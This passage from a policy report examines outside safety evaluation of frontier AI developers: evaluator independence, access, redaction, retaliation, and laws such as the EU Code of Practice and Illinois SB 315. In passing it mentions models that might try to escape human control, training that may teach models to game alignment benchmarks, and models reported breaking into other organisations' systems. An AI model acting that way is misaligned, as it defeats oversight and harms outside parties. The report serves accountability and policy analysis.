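A developer can punish an evaluator without going to court, by declining to renew a contract, withdrawing free usage or cancelling an office pass. The letter specifically mentions lawsuits and funding, and a contract that covered only those would leave the evaluator exposed to the easiest form of retaliation.

Lawsuits are the easiest to prevent on paper, with the kind of promise not to sue described earlier. That promise matters more inside a company, where an evaluator sees so many secrets that almost any critical report could prompt a claim for breach of confidence. Companies and evaluators have said much more publicly about redaction than about such promises, so it is hard to tell how well current teams are protected.

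METR is now well funded. In August it announced that it had received commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, almost five times what it had told donors it could use for its main work in 2026. If Anthropic had objected to the conclusions of the November assessment, METR could still have paid its staff.

However, if Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR would lose its access to the private reports and the staff, and donors couldn't replace either. Amodei's public commitment to ongoing access gives some protection, because people would notice if he broke it. Apollo, which generally charges for its work, has less financial independence and less protection against losing access. Its pilot lasts four months, and OpenAI will read what Apollo wrote before deciding whether to invite it back.

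A fixed notice period would help stop developers from ending an engagement to block a report they dislike. A developer could still leave, but it would have to give, for example, six months' notice and let evaluators finish and publish their current work.

### OpenAI's terms and Altman's pledge

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI signed the November agreements, since nobody forced it to, and he considers all four assessors credible. But he concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access. An employee on OpenAI's risk team can presumably follow a problem from one model to another, while Apollo gets selected models and checkpoints. Mowshowitz says some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

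OpenAI calls this the first phase of embedded assessment and links it to its commitments under the White House Accord. It says access depends on what each evaluation needs and can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this plausibly satisfies the Accord, but it bothers him that OpenAI mentioned the Accord and not Altman's much stronger pledge. He reads the omission as an apparent retreat, though he hopes the pilot will lead to something better.

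The criticism seems right about access. A promise of "some of the same internal resources" falls short of a promise of employee-level access, even if the work is called embedded. A pilot is a sensible way to begin, but Altman's pledge would be more believable if OpenAI said when the next phase would start and what it would add.

OpenAI's publication terms look better than Mowshowitz's verdict might suggest. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affected its conclusions, and its two reports must list questions it couldn't assess. METR got broader access at Anthropic but then lost most of its best evidence to redaction. Apollo may see less but be able to publish more of what it sees. Readers can compare the two evaluations once Apollo's reports appear.

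### Whether developers act on findings

A developer can ignore an evaluator's results even if the evaluator has excellent access and publishes everything. The evidence so far, from a handful of engagements, is mildly encouraging. After the March pilot, Anthropic fixed some of the weaknesses METR found. When METR reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, it counted eight of its 17 recommendations as adopted.

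In a more detailed example, METR (2026) published two reviews in May of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. The first covered the original text, and the second took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public version. METR promised another review if the changes materially affected its opinion, and included an appendix on how its two reviews differed. Readers could therefore see both the original criticism and the response, which they couldn't have done if Anthropic had quietly corrected its report before anyone published.

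A count of adopted recommendations can overstate how responsive a developer is to evaluators. Companies will tend to accept the easiest suggestions first, and for gpt-oss OpenAI considered only suggestions that it could carry out quickly. The important test is how a developer responds when a finding would delay a release or a large training run. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some training to improve safety after this year's incidents. This shows they can slow down when something has gone publicly wrong, but it is less clear that they would do so because an evaluator working inside the company told them to.

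Charnock and colleagues propose that each developer name a senior employee who must review the findings and oversee the response. The developer would publish the recommendations it intends to adopt and report on its progress. Evaluators would take serious or unresolved concerns to an oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The evaluators would also publish detailed reports at least quarterly, including any recommendations the developer hadn't yet addressed. Evaluators who remain on site can also test whether a fix works and keeps working after the next system change.

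Cotra supports a role for outside evaluators but thinks it is too early to talk about "verifying" and "auditing". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it's hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. An evaluator inside the company could confirm that the developer ran every test correctly and reported every score honestly, and still not know whether the model is safe.

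Cotra wants the evidence about risk to be public because nobody can develop good safety standards while relying on someone else's opaque judgement. METR's November assessment is a good example of this problem. METR had excellent access and told readers frankly how uncertain it was, but other researchers couldn't use its best evidence to improve the method.

Anthropic answers that the evidence could accelerate other developers. That has some force against Cotra in particular, since her concern comes partly from how fast AI is already moving. But it applies much better to evidence about training methods than to records of how a model misbehaved or how long staff took to notice. A developer could publish far more of those records while keeping its training methods private.

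## Laws and public commitments that call for outside evaluation

Anthropic and OpenAI invited outside evaluators, but either company could stop doing so. A law can require outside evaluation, which creates steady demand for evaluators, and can guarantee them a minimum of access. But it may still leave them open to lawsuits and let the developer pick a lenient evaluator.

In the decision rule from the start of the report, the unprotected evaluator faced $450,000 in costs and risks for a gain of $300,000. Suppose a new law brings in enough other customers that the evaluator could replace half of any work it lost after an unwelcome finding. That saves $50,000, and the evaluator still declines. Now suppose the law also stops the developer from suing over good-faith work, and that the developer accounts for three-quarters of the legal risk. The expected legal loss falls from $200,000 to $50,000,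 the total comes to $250,000, and the evaluator goes ahead. (These numbers are invented too.)

| | EU Code of Practice | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary to sign; EU enforcement powers began in August | Signed in July; audits start in 2028 | In force | Signed in September |
| Who must be evaluated | Signatories' most capable models, with two exceptions | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Nobody | Six companies, by their own promise |
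| Who chooses and pays | The developer chooses; no fixed rule on payment | The developer does both | The developer, if it wants an evaluator | The developer chooses; nothing on payment |
| Guaranteed access | "Adequate" access, with examples | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | None | None |
| Protection for evaluators | No retaliation against those testing released models | None against lawsuits | None | None |
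| If the developer refuses | It must show compliance another way or risk a large fine | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | No penalty | Bad publicity |

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act allows either internal or external testing, but the Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign, requires them to bring in outside evaluators. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, which gives companies a strong reason to sign.

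Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions. A company can skip this evaluation if it has already shown that the model is about as safe as another model, or if it can't secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

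The first exception makes sense for a minor update. But the comparison rests partly on benchmark scores, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The developer usually produces those scores, and measurements of models like GPT-5.6 Sol are so uncertain that a company comparing two such models would have a lot of room to find them similar.

The second exception stops a shortage of evaluators from blocking every release. While the EU was drafting the Code, the think tank interface argued for outside assessment by default, with an exemption only after a four-week search. The final text gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search. A developer could still deliberately deter applicants by offering a low fee or unattractive publication terms, then report that nobody suitable had applied.

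Appendix 3.4 gives examples of what "adequate" access might include, such as the model's internal activity, its reasoning traces, the raw scores behind its choice of words, and the versions with the fewest safeguards. Most evaluators have had much less access than this. But because these are only examples, a company can argue that a particular evaluation needs less. Charnock and colleagues proposed the three access levels described earlier because of this vagueness.

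The Code's rules for monitoring models after release also contain a safe harbor. Signatories give selected outside evaluators free access and promise no legal or technical retaliation for testing or publishing. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data or endanger the public, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. The promise not to retaliate covers account bans as well as lawsuits, as researchers had asked in 2024. It binds only the developer, so it doesn't stop a copyright owner from suing or a prosecutor from bringing charges. Because the safe harbor is limited to the period after release, an evaluator testing a model before then has to negotiate its own protection.

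#### What happens to a company that refuses

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, model access, or recalls under the EU AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

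Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, but companies that don't sign still have to comply with the Act. Even if a company argues that its own tests are enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can fine a developer that denies them access. These experts would be in a much stronger position than a contracted evaluator, because the developer doesn't choose them or decide whether to invite them back.

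#### Scoring evaluators on independence

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines an independent external evaluator as one that has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory and reaches its conclusions free from the signatory's control. This is looser than requiring no ties at all. The definition sets no figure for financial dependence, but an evaluator that gets 3% of its income from a developer would probably pass, and one that gets 80% would probably fail. The "operational" criterion could also be a problem for evaluators like METR, whose staff use free tokens from developers in their daily work.

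The European AI Office, which oversees these rules, is trying to make the test more precise by scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal at a workshop with experts from 19 organisations on July 15, 2026, and published its report on the workshop on October 21. In *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the Commission says participants responded positively but suggested clarifying how the system would score financial and management independence. The AI Office says the report reflects its current view, which may change.

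A good score could help a new evaluator that has no reputation yet, and a poor one would make it harder for a developer to present a weak evaluator as a serious one. It is difficult to decide how strict the rule should be, because several of the most experienced evaluators have sold work to developers or hired developers' former staff. A strict rule could exclude them, and signatories could then use the exception for those who search for an evaluator and fail to find one.

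### Illinois SB 315

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The bill made Illinois the third state with a law on frontier AI safety, after California and New York, and the first to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026).

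The audit duty covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A start-up with $400 million in revenue would be exempt even if its model were equally powerful.

#### An audit against the company's own promises

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and the law's other publication rules, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

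The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from asking companies to document their safety processes to asking them to show that those processes work. But as *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out, auditors will check each company against its own standards, and those can be very flexible. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's framework, which promises outside evaluation "when available and feasible", and Anthropic's, which provides for it "as appropriate". An auditor would struggle to call a missing evaluation a breach of either commitment.

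The law may discourage firm promises. A company that commits to having outsiders test every model and misses one release has a deviation in its published audit report and may have to pay a fine, while a company that commits only to considering outside tests can do none and still get a clean report. The Act limits this problem by listing ten subjects that every framework must address. It also makes companies publish and justify any material change within 30 days, so customers and journalists can at least see when a company weakens its promises.

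#### Choosing and paying the auditor

Under the Act, the developer hires the auditor and can pay it, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, that rule should prevent it from hiring Goodfire, but OpenAI could. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is less clear whether Anthropic could hire Accenture, which has invested alongside it and helps clients use its products.

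The Illinois audit system is uncomfortably close to the one that failed in Gujarat. Gujarat at least certified its auditors and limited how long they could stay with a plant, and Illinois does neither. Illinois requires auditors to disclose their methods, conflicts of interest and the names of everyone involved, which may make a careless firm worry more about its reputation. But nobody rechecks a sample of the audits, so someone reading a favourable report usually can't tell if it is wrong.

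Large developers must pay fees to cover the cost of running the law, in proportion to a share that the state emergency management agency estimates. Legislators could also have used these fees to pay auditors chosen by the agency.

Auditors must have experience employing or contracting specialists in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in a few technical consultants. Such a firm might assess internal controls better than a research group would alone, but the quality of its audit would depend on how much influence the consultants have.

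#### Access and refusal

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act. For security reasons, the developer can require auditors to read documents at its offices, and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act doesn't specifically mention access to the model. An auditor who wants to test whether a monitoring system works, rather than read a description of it, might have to argue that the test is "reasonably necessary".

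A developer that doesn't get an audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and it would be a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. A company of that size seems unlikely to hire an auditor purely to avoid the fine, though it might do so to avoid bad publicity.

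Withholding documents from an auditor is harder to punish, because the Act's list of punishable violations includes failing to have the required audit but doesn't mention denying access. The Attorney General would have to argue that an audit without the necessary documents wasn't the audit the law requires. The state would also first have to learn of the problem, most likely from the auditor.

#### What the auditor risks

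The Act gives the auditor no protection from lawsuits and expressly preserves other parties' rights under existing law. A developer could sue for breach of confidence, and an investor could claim to have relied on a careless report. The lead auditor has to sign the report and certify its results, which gives the investor an obvious defendant. In the decision rule, such a mandate brings auditors more work but could also raise their chance of a legal loss.

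The Act's whistleblower rules protect a developer's employees who deal with critical safety incidents, but they don't mention the auditor's staff. The Act does help auditors a little by exempting any working papers that reach the state from public records requests, though a court could still order the auditor to hand them over.

An auditor can try to negotiate the missing protection by contract, and the law strengthens the auditor's bargaining position by requiring the developer to hire one every year. An indemnity for accidents would suit the audit better than one for careless conclusions, for the reasons financial regulators have given.

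The auditor also has no guaranteed right to publish. The developer publishes the report within 30 days of receiving it and can redact trade secrets and material that affects security or public safety. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The state's copy can have the same redactions, so if a company removed most of the important evidence, as Anthropic did from METR's November assessment, officials might be no more able than the public to judge the conclusion. The company must keep an unredacted copy, which the Attorney General could seek in a lawsuit.

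### California, New York and the federal draft

The Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins says neither the California nor the New York law requires an audit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, that would have required one.

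Under SB 53, large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and report how much outside evaluators were involved with each new model. A company can comply by reporting that it used none, but the requirement still creates some demand for evaluators because that report looks bad beside a competitor's detailed one. SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could deter a company from exaggerating what its evaluators did. Neither rule gives evaluators access or protection.

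SB 53 did little to help outside evaluators after the break-in at Hugging Face. Goyal and colleagues note that the incident didn't trigger the law's mandatory reporting, because SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly, mostly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. OpenAI invited three researchers to conduct the only outside investigation, which covered seven questions agreed in advance. Illinois uses much the same definition, so a similar break-in might not be reportable there either.

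U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Under the draft, the federal government would license and oversee "independent verification organizations", which large frontier developers would hire to perform audits (DLA Piper, 2026). It was still a discussion draft in July 2026. Virginia has passed a law, SB 384, that requires state officials to study a similar system.

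Licensing would normally let a government revoke the licenses of auditors who do bad work, a power Illinois lacks. But if developers choose among the licensed auditors, they can still choose the most lenient. The clearinghouse proposal discussed earlier would assign the auditor instead.

Illinois's SB 315 lets developers comply by following designated federal rules instead, but only if those rules include independent audits at least as strict as its own. This gives companies less reason to lobby for a weak federal audit to avoid the state one, unless Congress overrides state law altogether.

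### The White House Accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Under the accord, companies should have four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside assessment, and an independent board committee that receives the reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

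According to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The evaluator would assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".

That wording covers the controls around a model but doesn't require anyone to test what the model can do. It doesn't guarantee the evaluator any particular access or legal protection. The reports go to the board committee, so a company could keep its pledge with a narrow review that the public never sees.

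Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. For example, a firm could help design a company's safety controls and then be paid to assess them. Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance, and would benefit from stricter qualification rules, but the objection is still correct. Desai also describes a realistic risk that customers will mistake a favourable report on a narrow subject for an endorsement of the whole system.

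No regulator enforces the Accord, and Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. According to the same report, Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formal industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

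The pledge may still have had some effect. OpenAI linked its November agreements with four assessors to the Accord, and the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. State laws could also give the pledge a little legal force. If a company falsely announced that an independent evaluator had approved its controls, California could treat this as a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, as could Illinois from 2027.

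### Lower penalties for companies that report problems

Once an audit can lead to a fine, the developer has a new reason to prefer an auditor who finds nothing. One proposal would reduce the penalty for companies that find a problem through an audit, report it promptly and fix it.

Suppose a company discovers a violation that carries a $1 million fine, and there is a 20% chance that the state would find it anyway. Keeping quiet costs an expected $200,000, while reporting costs the full $1 million. If d is the discount for reporting and q is the chance of getting caught, a company that cares only about the fine will report when

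d > 1 − q

The discount here has to be more than 80%. If regulators inspected more often and raised the chance of discovery to 50%, a discount of just over 50% would be enough. Leniency therefore works best when the regulator also finds some violations itself.

The US Environmental Protection Agency has had a policy like this for decades. It can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and normally corrects it within 60. The agency can still recover any money the company gained from the violation. The policy excludes violations found through monitoring or audits that the law already requires. If AI regulators copied that condition, a company could get a reduced fine for problems found in a deeper evaluation than the law requires, but not for those found in its compulsory Illinois audit. This seems the better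 use of leniency, since it rewards work that wouldn't otherwise happen.

SB 315 has no such clause, and at its current penalties a discount would be a weak incentive. A full waiver would save a company at most $1 million on a first violation, while a delayed launch could cost it many times that. In Europe, where the maximum fine could be €600 million, leniency would be worth much more.

None of this changes the chance or size of the evaluator's legal losses. If an evaluator's test damages a hospital's computers, a discount on the developer's fine doesn't pay the hospital or the evaluator's lawyers, so leniency for the developer is a poor substitute for an indemnity. The evaluator may benefit indirectly, because a finding that costs the developer less may annoy it less, which lowers the evaluator's chance of losing later work (r in the decision rule).

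Leniency can also protect the company too much. A discount on a government fine leaves injured people free to sue, but SB 813, as introduced in California in 2025, would have given developers a defence against some injury claims if an approved private body had certified their AI. Injured people would then have borne more of the loss from a mistaken certificate, and developers would have had a strong reason to choose whichever body certified most easily.

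### Are mandatory audits a good idea?

A mandate applies to careful and careless developers alike, so a company that expects a bad result can't decline to be evaluated. It also gives evaluators a reason to invest in staff and security before they have a contract. Writing about Europe, interface hoped that a default requirement would give new evaluators enough certainty to enter the market.

Compulsory audits can also find problems that a test of the finished model would miss. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems. An auditor examining internal controls, as Illinois will require, would have had reason to ask what happened to those warnings. This is one of the best arguments for auditing a company's conduct, even though such an audit can't establish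 that its models are safe.

Critics who expect mandatory audits to become box-ticking can point to New York City's audit law for AI hiring tools. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audit reports from only 18. Many of the others may not have used a tool the law covered, but outsiders couldn't tell because employers had so much freedom to decide whether it applied to them. SB 315 avoids that problem by using computing power and revenue to determine which companies it covers, but it still lets each company write the standards its auditor will apply.

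A more serious worry is that audits could protect companies more than the public. After an accident, a developer could show a court several years of clean reports as evidence that it took care. That would be fair if the audits were thorough, but if they only confirmed that the company followed its own modest framework, they would make it look more careful than it was, and people it had harmed might find it harder to win compensation. A law can reduce this danger by requiring each report to describe what the auditor didn't examine. SB 315 requires reports to describe the methods and the information reviewed, but not what was left out.

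The most practical objection is that there may be too few evaluators, and how serious this is depends on what the law requires. If ten developers each needed an annual compliance audit that took as much work as METR's assessment of research at Anthropic (27.5 person-weeks), the total would be 275 person-weeks a year, or about six people working full time. The market can probably supply that many evaluators by 2028.

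Testing every important model would take much more work. If those ten developers each release four models a year, each model needs tests for four kinds of risk, and each test takes three people four weeks, the tests would take 1,920 person-weeks a year, or about 42 full-time specialists. The numbers of developers, models and tests are invented, but for comparison, METR has roughly 25 technical staff, who also have other work. A strict rule could therefore bring in unqualified evaluators or delay releases until the few qualified ones are available. The EU's exceptions are a reasonable response to this shortage, although they would be easier to defend if they expired as more evaluators became available.

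Desai adds that an expensive audit could shut out smaller developers and suggests matching the requirements to the risk. The revenue threshold in SB 315 protects small companies from the cost, but a small company can also train a dangerous model. Public money could pay for evaluating such a model, so that testing would depend on the model's abilities and the company's size would affect only who pays.
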